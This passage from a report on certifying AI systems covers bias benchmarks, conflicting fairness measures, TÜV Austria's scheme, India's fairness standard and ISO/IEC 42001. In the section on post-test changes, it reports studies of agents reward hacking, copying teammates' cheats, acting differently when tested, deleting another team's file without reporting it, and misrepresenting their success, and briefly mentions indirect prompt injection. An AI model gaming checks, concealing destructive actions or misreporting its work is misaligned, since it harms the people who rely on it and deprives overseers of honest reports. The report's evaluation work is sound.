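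The average is 0.12. A buyer choosing among the three sizes of Meta's Llama-2 would have picked the middle one, which was the least biased on the short test by all three measures. It was the least biased in three of the nine realistic comparisons, as many as a random pick would be expected to get. Among seven models, the least biased on the short test was never the least biased on the matching realistic test.

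Results on the realistic tests did not predict each other either. Averaged over the three measures, the correlation was 0.04 between bedtime stories and character sketches, 0.06 between stories and English exercises, and 0.18 between sketches and exercises. This is a more serious problem for certification than the short test's failure, because using a longer test would not solve it. A certifier who replaced the short test with bedtime stories would still learn very little about English exercises.

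### How far to trust the result

The experiment covered only nine models: three sizes of Llama-2, four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM, GPT-4 and Mixtral. The last two were left out of the comparison with the short test because their providers did not reveal next-word probabilities. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual level, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The short test's failure to ever pick the winner among the seven is also weak evidence, because nine independent random picks would all miss about a quarter of the time.

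The short test may also be unusually poor. The next word after "accountant is" will seldom be "he" or "she", so the score may depend on the ratio of two tiny probabilities. An earlier version of the paper, by Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), partly answers this objection. Its stereotype score came from a different test, in which the model must work out whether "he" or "she" refers to, say, a physician or a secretary. The Llama-2 model that did best on that test was not the least stereotyped in any of the three realistic tasks.

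All of these models are now old, and the study does not cover race, age or first language. It concludes only that nobody yet has the evidence to treat standard benchmarks as reliable proxies for bias in use. That is still a problem for a certifier, who needs positive evidence that the test predicts what the buyer cares about.

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem. When language models took a multi-subject exam under different personas, their scores hardly varied with the persona, and the small differences looked mostly random. The models showed clearer signs of bias when they graded a user's answers, and pronounced bias when they advised users on salary negotiations. A district choosing a tutoring chatbot from the exam results alone would have thought the models fair, even though such a chatbot spends much of its time grading answers.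 Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, likewise criticises BBQ and similar benchmarks for testing what a model says when asked directly about a stereotype, but not what it writes unprompted in a story.

In the 2025 experiment, Lum and colleagues used the Llama-2 models to try ten rewordings of the short test and ten of each realistic task. The results varied much more on the short test, so a realistic test may measure the one use it represents more consistently. Lum and colleagues also expect standard benchmarks to remain useful, partly because a complicated prompt can hide abilities that show up in a model's word probabilities.

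Even the realistic tasks only approximated real use. Lum and colleagues did not compare them with how people write prompts, or measure any effect on a child or a language learner. They warn that an English teacher should not choose a model based on their results, and should instead test models for the intended use.

### Does the test measure what its name promises?

Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures the quality, or "construct", that it claims to measure. A set of fraction problems might have high construct validity as a test of whether a chatbot can solve them, but it would be a much worse test of whether the chatbot can teach fractions, since many people who can add a half to a third cannot explain how to an eleven-year-old.

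*Measuring what Matters* (2025) used 29 expert reviewers to assess 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half of the benchmarks were meant to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, that lack a clear or agreed definition. Only 16 per cent of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Readers of the other 84 per cent often can't tell whether a two-point lead is real or due to chance in the choice of questions.

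The review covers how researchers design and report benchmarks, so it does not prove that any particular score is wrong. A badly described benchmark may still measure something useful. Researchers can also fix the faults, and the review includes a checklist for defining the quality they want to measure and justifying their choice of tasks. But a certification body that wanted to use an existing benchmark today would have to do much of that work itself, and would then be certifying against its own test.

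### "Unbiased" has no single meaning

Even if a certifier could measure a chatbot's behaviour in the district accurately, the conflict between definitions of fairness would remain. Dropping the requirement to flag both groups at the same rate would not resolve it.

The two groups of 100 pupils again include 50 in group A and 20 in group B who need extra help. A realistic chatbot makes mistakes, and the district might want it to make them evenly. It could ask for equal precision, meaning that a flag is equally likely to be right in both groups. It could also ask for an equal detection rate, so that pupils who need help are equally likely to be flagged, and an equal false positive rate, so that pupils who don't need help are equally likely to be flagged. Suppose precision and detection are both 80 per cent in each group.

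| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils who need help | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, flagged (80%) | 40 | 16 |
| All flags, if 80% are right | 50 | 20 |
| Mistaken flags | 10 | 4 |
| Pupils who need no help | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The chatbot meets two of the requirements exactly, but pupils who need no help are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A as in the other group. No adjustment can remove this gap while precision and detection stay at 80 per cent in both groups.

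The general rule is in Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Let *p* be the share of a group that needs help (the base rate), *v* the precision and *d* the detection rate. In a group of *N* pupils, the chatbot correctly flags *pdN*. These are a fraction *v* of all its flags, so it must have issued *pdN/v* flags, of which *pdN(1 − v)/v* were mistaken. Dividing the mistaken flags by the *(1 − p)N* pupils who need no help gives

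false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *d*

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20 per cent, for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5 per cent, for group B. If *v* and *d* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the chatbot never raises a mistaken flag or never detects anyone.

Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people as higher-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high score was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Both claims could be true because the groups' recorded reoffending rates differed.

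Under the formula, a chatbot can satisfy all three requirements if the base rates are equal. If they differ, it can satisfy two but not the third. The district could require 80 per cent detection and a 20 per cent false positive rate in both groups, but then only half the flags in group B would be right. Or it could require 80 per cent precision and a 5 per cent false positive rate in both groups, but then the chatbot would find only 20 per cent of the pupils in group A who need help.

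Greater accuracy also reduces the conflict. If precision and detection both rise to 95 per cent, the false positive rates become 5 per cent and 1.25 per cent, and a certificate that allowed gaps of up to five percentage points could cover all three measures. A developer cannot use the formula to justify a wider gap than the base rates require. The formula also assumes that the base rates are correct. If teachers have been overlooking pupils in group B who need help, the true figure is higher than 20, and every number in the table is wrong.

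So a certifier has to choose a measure and defend the choice. New York City's rules for hiring tools, for instance, use impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from each group.

The same arithmetic gives another reason why a score measured in one place does not carry over to another. Suppose that in every district the chatbot detects 80 per cent of pupils who need help and mistakenly flags 20 per cent of the others. In a district where half the pupils need help, 80 per cent of its flags are right. Where a fifth need help, half its flags are right, and where a twentieth do, about 17 per cent are. A certificate stating "80 per cent of flags are correct" would be true in the first district but badly misleading in the third.

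### What changes after the test

The chatbot will also change before long. When the developer replaces the underlying model, the newer version may be better on average but worse at explaining fractions to language learners.

The supplier can also rewrite its instructions to the model, known as the system prompt. Changing "give the answer" to "ask a guiding question first" alters almost every conversation. The effects can be hard to predict. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models increasingly strict instructions not to cheat on cybersecurity exercises. The overall rate of cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but it rose in four models.

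Connecting a model to tools also changes what is being tested. A calculator would probably reduce a chatbot's arithmetic errors. Web search would make its answers depend on pages written after the assessment. Access to school records would give it each pupil's name and first language, so a bias that depends on knowing who the pupil is could appear for the first time.

Other AI systems can have an even larger effect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task in a way that satisfies an automatic check. The experiments used 20,111 AI agents, systems that take actions as well as producing text, built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated in 94 per cent of cases after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating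 neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. An assessor who tested one agent alone would have correctly recorded a low rate of cheating, but that rate did not hold once agents saw others cheat.

Models may also act differently when they can tell that someone is testing them.

A certificate could name the exact model version, system prompt and tools, and lapse when any of them changes, in line with what Brundage and colleagues want for audits. If a proper test costs $40,000 and the supplier updates its chatbot every month, testing every update would cost $480,000 a year. Most updates presumably change little, so the certifier could run a short automatic test after each one and repeat the full assessment only if the results changed. This seems sensible for overall accuracy but works less well for bias, which takes a large sample to detect.

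### What Gray Swan can compare

Behaviour can still be measured. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Its reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, the scores range from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

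*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent assigned to free space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The test scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

Every model faces the same scenarios, so a buyer can compare models, which most model cards do not allow. Chance could not plausibly produce a gap of 62 percentage points. The tracker also shows differences between models from the same developer. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs, about an eighth of the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1 per cent and its successor, Opus 5.5, scored 4.1 per cent, so a certificate for one would have described the other poorly.

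A model that behaves well on one test may not behave well on another. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places for reward hacking, but Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

Measuring cheating is harder than marking fraction problems, because someone has to recognise it. Evaluators usually rely on human inspection or on another language model as judge, and both can be unreliable (Efroni, 2026, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*). An AI judge may have to find a single dishonest command among hundreds of honest ones. On HackBench, Meta's test of this skill, the best model scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision with detection (杨, 2026, *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*).

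Government evaluators qualify their results accordingly. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats the cheating rates from its automated monitor as lower bounds. NIST, the American standards agency, says its figures show what its tool detected and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". Efroni's solution is to plant known opportunities to cheat in the tasks, so that software can reliably detect when an agent takes one. This would suit a certifier, but it catches only the kinds of cheating that someone anticipated.

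### From a ranking to a certificate

Gray Swan already supplies several things a certificate needs. It is independent of the developers in the sense that it writes the tests, runs them on new releases and publishes every result. According to Faisal, it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. An accreditation body would want to look closely at those sales.

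A buyer can see from a ranking that one model cheats less than another, but not whether a rate of 4.1 per cent is acceptable, because there is no pass mark. That rate might be acceptable for an agent that drafts worksheets, since a teacher will read them, but it is probably far too high for one that can delete the district's files. A pass mark would also be hard to apply. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so if the limit were 5 per cent, nobody could say with confidence whether the model had met it. More repeats would narrow the range for these 25 scenarios, but the buyer's own use is in effect another scenario, which the test did not include.

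Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, and any certifier would have the same good reason to do so. But this secrecy prevents a second laboratory from repeating the test and a buyer from seeing how closely the scenarios resemble its own work. An accredited body could share the items with other accredited bodies under confidentiality rules.

The largest gap is the one Lum and colleagues found for bias. To close it, someone would have to show that models which cheat less in the 25 scenarios also cheat less in offices and schools. Early evidence from real use comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), which examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents and found that the agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent. This figure can't be compared directly with Gray Swan's scores, because the behaviour,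 the tasks and the mix of models all differ. A proper check would measure the same kind of cheating by the same models in both settings and compare the rankings, as Lum and colleagues did with bedtime stories. If the rankings agreed across many kinds of work, a general certificate of behaviour would start to look feasible. Otherwise, an assessor could still specify the use in advance and test the model only for that use.

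## Certifying one model for one defined use: TÜV Austria and India's fairness standard

At TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, an applicant defines one use for a model, and the company's auditors assess the model for that use alone. TÜV Austria began developing the scheme in 2019 with the Institute for Machine Learning at Johannes Kepler University Linz. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) introduced the scheme's catalogue of about 200 requirements on software security, the model and its data, and ethics and data protection. A second edition followed in 2025.

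According to *Solution*, TÜV AUSTRIA's web page on the scheme, a certificate confirms that an application is robust, safe and suitable for its defined uses. This is much closer than a SOC 2 report to what the school district wants. But a tutoring chatbot does not yet qualify, because the scheme accepts only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer, such as photographs marked "scratched" or "intact".

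### Defining the use

*Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023) sets out the reasoning behind the scheme. Nobody can work out from a large model's parameters how it will behave, and a model that handles three inputs correctly may fail on a fourth. The paper compares it to a kitchen knife that cuts broccoli and watermelon but not one variety of apple. The remedy is to test the model on randomly selected inputs and count the failures. To do that, the tester first has to define which inputs the model is meant to handle and who will use it.

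*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) divides this definition into three parts: the use and its operating conditions, the technical requirements for the inputs, and a sampling procedure that an outsider could follow. In the paper's example of a model that detects scratches in the paint of metal parts, the definition would state which machine makes the parts, which sizes and colours the model can handle, and how sharp the photographs must be.

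The sampling method can greatly change the result. Suppose 80 per cent of the parts are blue and 20 per cent are red, and the model judges 85 per cent of the blue parts correctly but only 5 per cent of the red ones. On a simple random sample it scores 69 per cent. If the tester draws equal numbers of each colour, it scores 45 per cent. Both scores are correct, but the first estimates how often the model will be right about the parts the factory produces, while the second gives the rare colour as much weight as the common one. A school district with few pupils learning English would face the same choice between sampling methods.

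### Setting the pass mark

The applicant must next derive minimum performance requirements from an analysis of the risks. It decides what failure rate would be tolerable and then has to show that the model stays below it, whereas engineers usually take a component's failure rate as given and calculate the risk from it. A wrong answer about fractions might be tolerable 2 per cent of the time, because a teacher will probably notice. A careless reply to a pupil who mentions self-harm would need a far lower limit.

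For fairness, the applicant also chooses a measure that suits the use and sets a limit before the test. The applicant must defend the choice of measure to an auditor, although the conflict between fairness measures remains.

The auditors check that the pass marks are reasonable, but each pass mark is specific to one application. Two certified systems may have met quite different pass marks, so a buyer needs to read the requirement as well as the certificate.

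### How many tests are enough

The last step is to test the model on samples that its developers have never seen. Nessler and colleagues want testers to draw these samples after training has finished, and they reject a fixed official test set. They argue that if a valuable certificate depended on such a set, nobody could rule out that information about it had leaked into training. Each assessment therefore needs fresh samples, which must also be independent of each other. Thirty questions from each of ten pupils reveal less than one question from each of 300, because a pupil who confuses the chatbot once will probably do so again.

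If a model fails at a true rate of *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model with a 1 per cent failure rate therefore has a 0.99^300 chance of passing 300 tests in a row, or just under 5 per cent, and a model that fails more often has an even lower chance. So if 300 tests produce no failures, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. In general, *n* tests without a failure support a rate below about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Supporting a rate below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

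The numbers rise if the model makes any mistakes during the test.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

Schweighofer and colleagues give an example with a lower threshold, in which a model must be right more than 90 per cent of the time and gets 94 per cent of its test cases right. With 100 cases it does not pass, because a model that was only 90 per cent accurate would have about a 12 per cent chance of scoring at least as well. With 200 cases that chance falls to about 3 per cent, and the model passes.

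Small samples can also cause good models to fail. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the permitted 1 per cent, would get through 300 test cases without a failure only 22 per cent of the time. The developer of such a chatbot should pay for a larger test that allows a few failures.

The result holds only for the population that the tester sampled. If a sample of 300 includes only 15 pupils learning English, and the test finds no failures among them, the tester can claim only that the failure rate for that group is below about 18 per cent. The tester would have to seek out 300 such pupils to support the 1 per cent claim for them too. Nessler and colleagues accept that such large samples are often unavoidable.

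### From the test to the certificate

The audit that Winter and colleagues described in 2021 is less strict than this theory. The auditors read the applicant's documents, interview the people responsible and inspect records such as test reports and measurement results. If the applicant passes, they issue a certificate that is valid for three years, with a check every year and after any major change.

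How much the applicant must prove depends on the harm a failure could do, which the catalogue grades from 1 to 4. Level 2 covers limited and temporary injury, and level 3 covers failures that could kill someone. In 2021 TÜV Austria certified only levels 1 and 2. At level 2 the model has to pass a field test on entirely new data, but the catalogue required independent supervision of that test only from level 3 upwards. TÜV Austria could therefore certify a model based on a test that the developer ran itself, with the auditors checking the paperwork. Winter and colleagues also thought it often more constructive to check that a process exists than to verify that it is correct. The 2025 edition puts much more weight on statistical tests.

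TÜV Austria wrote the requirements and sells the audits, and no accreditation body oversees the scheme. Schweighofer and colleagues acknowledge this and say that "certification" means a statement of conformity with their own catalogue. The company gives applicants a list of the requirements but keeps the auditors' full version confidential, including its notes on what counts as proof. A buyer can therefore learn that a system passed, but not exactly what evidence the auditors accepted.

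It is also hard to tell how many systems have passed. The company's website lets visitors check individual certificates but gives no total, and Schweighofer and colleagues mention only "several audits". The market for this kind of certificate seems small. The German company TÜV SÜD put out a press release for a single certificate, its first under IEEE CertifAIEd, an international scheme that assesses the ethics of AI systems. The certificate went to an Austrian logistics start-up.

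### What the auditors found wrong

The best evidence that these audits are worth doing is the list of faults they have found. Schweighofer and colleagues do not count the faults, so we don't know which are most common, but many would have been invisible to a buyer.

Several involved data leakage, in which information about the test reaches the model during training and makes it look better than it is. Some developers had put images from one video sequence into both the training data and the test data. Others had adjusted the whole dataset before splitting it, so the training data already reflected the test data. In an early version of a well-known study on detecting pneumonia, researchers split 112,120 chest X-rays at random, although they came from only 30,805 patients, so the model could recognise patients it had already seen. When the researchers kept each patient's images together, performance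 fell.

Other developers had defined the use badly. One kind of system was meant for all of Europe but had been developed with data only from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Some developers had used image filters to imitate certain operating conditions in which they had never photographed objects.

The auditors found several forms of neglected bias. Some datasets under-represented groups that the system was supposed to serve. In other cases, an analysis of unusual inputs had pointed to a systematic weakness, but the developers ignored it because the overall score looked good enough. The auditors also found test sets too small to support any confident conclusion, and applicants who had no way to notice when the data changed after release.

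None of these faults would appear on a typical model card, but a competent outsider with access to the data could find most of them in a few days. This is a strong argument for certification, even where the certificate guarantees little.

### After the certificate

A certified system needs monitoring because the inputs it receives can drift away from those the testers sampled. Accuracy is hard to monitor directly, since someone has to supply the right answers, so Schweighofer and colleagues suggest monitoring the inputs instead. They show that if the correct answer to each input stays the same, the error rate cannot change by more than the distance between the old and new mixtures of inputs. Suppose that newly arrived pupils, whose questions are unlike any in the test, come to make up 10 per cent of a chatbot's traffic. Its error rate can then rise by at most 10 percentage points. The true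 rise may be close to zero, so a detected shift in inputs should lead to a spot check with fresh, marked examples.

TÜV Austria requires another assessment whenever the developer changes the model, but repeated testing raises the chance that an inadequate version will pass. A test at 95 per cent confidence passes an inadequate model up to 5 per cent of the time. If a developer submits three inadequate versions, the chance that at least one passes is up to 14 per cent. With twelve monthly updates, it is up to 46 per cent.

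One remedy is to divide the permitted 5 per cent chance of error among the planned updates in advance. With twelve updates, the first gets a twelfth of it, and showing that the failure rate is below 1 per cent then takes about 546 cases without a failure, instead of 299. If a version passes, its share carries over to the next, so a developer that keeps submitting good updates needs fewer cases each time. If a version fails, its share is lost. Schweighofer and colleagues describe this part of their work as ongoing research.

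### India's fairness standard

India has a voluntary national standard for a narrower question, the fairness of AI systems. In July 2023 the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), a technical body under the Department of Telecommunications, introduced TEC 57050:2023 for "Fairness Assessment and Rating of Artificial Intelligence Systems" (OpenGov Asia, 2024).

Agarwal, Kumar and Nene (2025), two of whom work at TEC, describe a three-step assessment in *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*. The assessor first uses a questionnaire to grade the risk of bias as high, medium or low, then chooses fairness measures and thresholds that suit the use, and finally tests the system and compares groups of people.

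The assessor then combines the results into a rating. For each attribute, such as sex or first language, the assessor takes the distance of every measure from its ideal value, squares the distances, averages them and takes the square root to get the Bias Index. The assessor combines the indices for all the attributes in the same way and subtracts the result from 1 to get the Fairness Score. A score near 1 means little measured bias.

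For example, the chatbot that flags pupils for extra help flagged 50 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B, a gap of 0.30. It found 80 per cent of the pupils who needed help in each group, so the gap in detection rates is zero. A third measure averages that gap with the gap in false positive rates (20 per cent against 5 per cent), which gives 0.075. The Bias Index is the square root of (0.30² + 0² + 0.075²)/3, or about 0.18, and the Fairness Score is 0.82.

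That score depends heavily on the assessor's choices. It would have been a perfect 1 if the assessor had used only the detection rate, and 0.70 with only the share of pupils flagged. Adding attributes can also change it. If the chatbot treats boys and girls identically, adding sex to the assessment raises the score from 0.82 to 0.87, though nothing has changed for group B. A buyer should ask for the separate results.

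Until recently, assessors also lacked software for the job. Two and a half years after the standard was introduced, *Nishpaksh* (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026) reported that practical tools to apply it "remain largely absent", which suggests that few organisations have completed an assessment. The paper presents a tool of the same name that runs the three steps and produces a report in TEC's certification format. Developers can use it to assess themselves, and outside auditors can use it too, so the same report could support either a declaration or a certificate in ISO/IEC terms.

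The tool's first trial shows how a fairness score can mislead. Prakash and colleagues trained three simple models on the COMPAS data about reoffending. They built one to be fair, as the baseline, and allowed racial or gender bias in the other two. The baseline has a gap of 0.187 between groups in the rate of positive predictions, against 0.106 for the model with racial bias, and it is also further from the ideal on the other four measures, although they describe it as the closest to parity. Their Bias Index measures distance from the baseline, whereas Agarwal and colleagues describe distance from ideal values. The baseline therefore gets a perfect score by definition, and a model that is fairer than the baseline gets a worse one. An independent reviewer should catch that kind of error before anyone relies on the rating.

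Like TÜV Austria's scheme, the standard focuses on supervised learning, mainly with tabular data. Agarwal and colleagues propose extending it to images, text and language models. Some of their proposed tests measure the probabilities a model assigns to particular words, much like the short test that Lum and colleagues found to be a poor guide to bias in longer writing.

South Korea also has a voluntary scheme. Its Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards and testing body, has certified the trustworthiness of AI products since late 2023. The Korean certificate is broader than the Indian rating because it covers matters such as safety and transparency as well as the treatment of different groups.

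### Trying a catalogue on a real system

Applying a certification catalogue is harder than writing one. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025) describes an attempt to apply one to the existing software behind an art installation called RIOT. A visitor watches a film about a riot while a webcam photographs their face. A small model classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the result determines how the film continues.

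Using TÜV Austria's catalogue would have required unpublished material, so the researchers chose a fully public one from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. It covers six kinds of risk. They graded four of them as medium for this system and examined two, reliability and fairness. They judged that the system could be certified for reliability if its testing and documentation were improved, but that certifying it for fairness would take significant further work, because its developers had not defined the groups to compare or a measure for comparing them.

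The model was in some ways easy to assess, because its code is public and it has only 15,640 adjustable parameters, while a modern chatbot has billions. But the researchers had to guess which version the installation used, and nobody was left to repair the faults they found. The model's failure on fairness is weak evidence about commercial products whose makers want a certificate.

Their experience of the catalogue probably applies more widely. The catalogue was thorough but slow to work through, with near-duplicate questions and little guidance on what counted as a good answer. It also dealt almost entirely with documentation and did not require the assessor to examine the code. An assessor could complete it without ever running the model, which is the opposite of what Nessler and colleagues recommend.

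Fairness also lags in the scheme that Forster, Schilling and colleagues describe in *AI Assessment in Practice* and are developing with the certification company CertX. They analysed 38 standards, laws and guidance documents and identified 95 technical methods for assessing models. The scheme has 62 objectives for human oversight and 36 for reliability, but the team has left fairness for a later stage.

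### One certificate for each use

A general-purpose model has no single domain to sample from. A certifier might instead issue a separate certificate for each use, such as tutoring eleven-year-olds in fractions or summarising council minutes.

Nessler and colleagues think first replies could be a basis for certification, because a tester can sample typical first messages and count the bad replies. They are much more pessimistic about later replies. A dissatisfied user rewords the request and tries again, in effect searching the model for a particular output, and a tester cannot predict from a random sample of prompts what a determined search will find. For example, a pupil who wants the chatbot to do their homework may need nine attempts but will eventually succeed.

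This seems right about determined users but too pessimistic about ordinary ones. The tester could sample whole sessions with randomly chosen pupils, which would include as much persistence as pupils normally show. The certificate would then cover normal use but not deliberate attacks. Testing sessions takes more work than testing single prompts, because pupils respond to what the chatbot has just said, so a tester can't replay old conversations to a new version. Schweighofer and colleagues still list models without a specific intended use as future work.

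TÜV Austria's public description of the scheme gives no prices, so this is a rough estimate. If a teacher takes ten minutes to mark a session and costs $60 an hour, marking costs $10 per session. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent in each of four groups of pupils takes at least 1,200 sessions, or $12,000. Testing fifty uses would cost $600,000, and repeating all the tests for monthly updates would cost $7.2 million a year. A limit of 0.1 per cent would multiply these totals by ten. Finding the pupils and auditing the documents would cost extra. Software can mark some answers, such as sums, at almost no cost, but it is less reliable at judging whether an explanation helped.

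A leading AI developer could afford the smaller of these sums, but a five-person firm would struggle to pay for even one use. If 300 districts with similar pupils and the same version of the chatbot shared the $12,000 for one use, each would pay $40.

The greater difficulty is deciding what the fifty uses are. A model's developer does not know how a district's pupils will phrase their questions or what instructions a supplier will add. The chatbot's supplier knows more about both, and can keep the same version for a school year if its contract with the developer allows. The supplier is therefore the more natural applicant, and the certificate would cover the chatbot instead of the underlying model.

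## ISO/IEC 42001: a certificate for the organisation, not the model

A supplier that cannot afford to certify its chatbot for one use can still apply for a certificate covering how it manages AI. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system. A certification body audits the organisation against them, as it would for information security under ISO/IEC 27001. The school district could reasonably count such a certificate in the supplier's favour, but the standard sets no pass mark for a chatbot's answers.

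### What the standard requires

Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply, whatever its size. The standard, ISO's *Information technology* (2023), sets out its main requirements in seven clauses.

| Clause | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Identify its role (such as developer, provider or user of AI), the people with an interest in its AI, and the boundaries of the management system |
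| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| 6. Planning | Decide which risks are acceptable, plan how to assess and treat risks, and set objectives |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and controlled documents |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the assessments and treatments, and reassess at planned intervals or when something significant changes |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, audit itself and have top management review the system |
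| 10. Improvement | Correct failures to meet the requirements and deal with their causes |

Annex A adds 38 controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk, in nine groups. For example, the supplier might record where its training data came from or give teachers a way to report harm. Most of the controls require the organisation to define or document something. For testing, it must document how it checks its AI system and what criteria it applies, but it chooses the criteria itself. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), an identical Indian edition, includes the guidance that accompanies the controls, under which an organisation can write "acceptable error rates" into its own evaluation plan.

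The organisation works out which controls its risks call for and checks them against Annex A for omissions. It then lists the necessary controls in a *statement of applicability*, with reasons for including some and excluding others. Because not every control is compulsory, two certified suppliers may have quite different controls.

The organisation must also carry out an *AI system impact assessment*, which considers how a system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies in the setting where people will use it. The organisation must document the result and take it into account when it assesses risks. For the chatbot, pupils still learning English are an obvious group to consider. But fairness appears only in the guidance, as one of several areas an assessment "can include", so a supplier could meet the standard without measuring error rates by first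 language.

### From scope to surveillance

Certification begins with defining the scope. ISOQAR, a British certification body accredited by UKAS, advises applicants in its *Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis* (2025) to state their role, their AI activities and the boundaries of those activities. BSI (2025), another British certifier, offers a preliminary assessment to settle the scope and check whether the applicant is ready.

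DQS's *ISO 42001 explained* describes a two-stage audit, followed by a certificate and periodic surveillance. In the first stage, auditors mainly read documents and judge whether the organisation is ready. In the second, they use interviews and records to check that staff do what the documents describe. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems, auditors return in the first and second years and carry out a renewal audit in the third.

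At first, certifiers had only these general rules. In July 2025 ISO's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), or ISO/IEC 42006, added rules specific to AI. Each auditor now needs at least four years' full-time experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI systems, 24 hours of training and recent practice in auditing. The audit team as a whole must know all the Annex A controls and understand data quality and bias. One year of AI experience seems modest for someone who has to question a leading developer about its tests, although the certifier must also match the team to the client's technology.

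The rules on independence are stricter. A certifier may not advise its client on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and may not carry out the client's internal audits, whatever they are called. It may check scope and readiness beforehand, which is the stated purpose of BSI's preliminary assessment. If the client wants to withhold confidential material, such as source code or raw data, the certifier must decide whether it can do an adequate audit without it. If not, the audit can't go ahead until the client grants access, which gives auditors more leverage than most outside evaluators of leading models have.

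### How a supplier with a known bias can pass

Suppose the supplier tests its chatbot and finds the gap described earlier, where it gives wrong answers to 3 per cent of fluent English speakers and 23 per cent of learners, or 5 per cent of users overall.

The supplier had written its risk criteria before the test. It would accept an overall error rate of up to 6 per cent, and a designated manager could accept a difference between groups if teachers could correct the mistakes. The supplier now records the gap and notes in its impact assessment that learners could fall behind in mathematics. It decides that retraining the model would cost too much and that withdrawing the chatbot from learners would lose sales. Instead, it adds a warning to the teachers' guide and plans another test in a year. The manager approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk.

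The auditor asks for the criteria, the test results, the impact assessment, the plan and the manager's approval. The supplier has them all, and they are consistent with one another. The auditor may well ask whether a printed warning helps, because the standard requires the supplier to verify that its treatments are effective. If the supplier can show that it is checking this, it can get its certificate even though the chatbot still gives wrong answers to learners nearly eight times as often as it gives them to fluent speakers.

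An auditor could object if the supplier had set a limit of ten percentage points on the gap and then ignored it, because that would be a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement. An auditor could also question a gap that appeared to break discrimination law, because the supplier's AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. But the auditor can't fail the supplier simply because 23 per cent is too high, since the standard has no figure to compare it with. A rival whose chatbot treated both groups equally could fail if it had kept no records of its tests.

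Accepting some risk is normal in any management system, and this supplier has at least measured its gap and recorded it. Many suppliers in Kuehnert and colleagues' study reported no results.

A valid certificate shows that an independent body audited the named organisation and found that its AI management system met ISO/IEC 42001 within a stated scope. The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability that the auditors used. The district can infer that someone at the supplier is responsible for AI risks and that a written impact assessment exists. It cannot infer how often the chatbot is wrong, how large the gap is or whether the district would have accepted that gap. The supplier's files may contain the answers, but the standard lets the supplier decide who sees the impact assessment. The district should therefore ask for that assessment, the test results and the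 record of accepted risks before signing a contract.

### The scope problem

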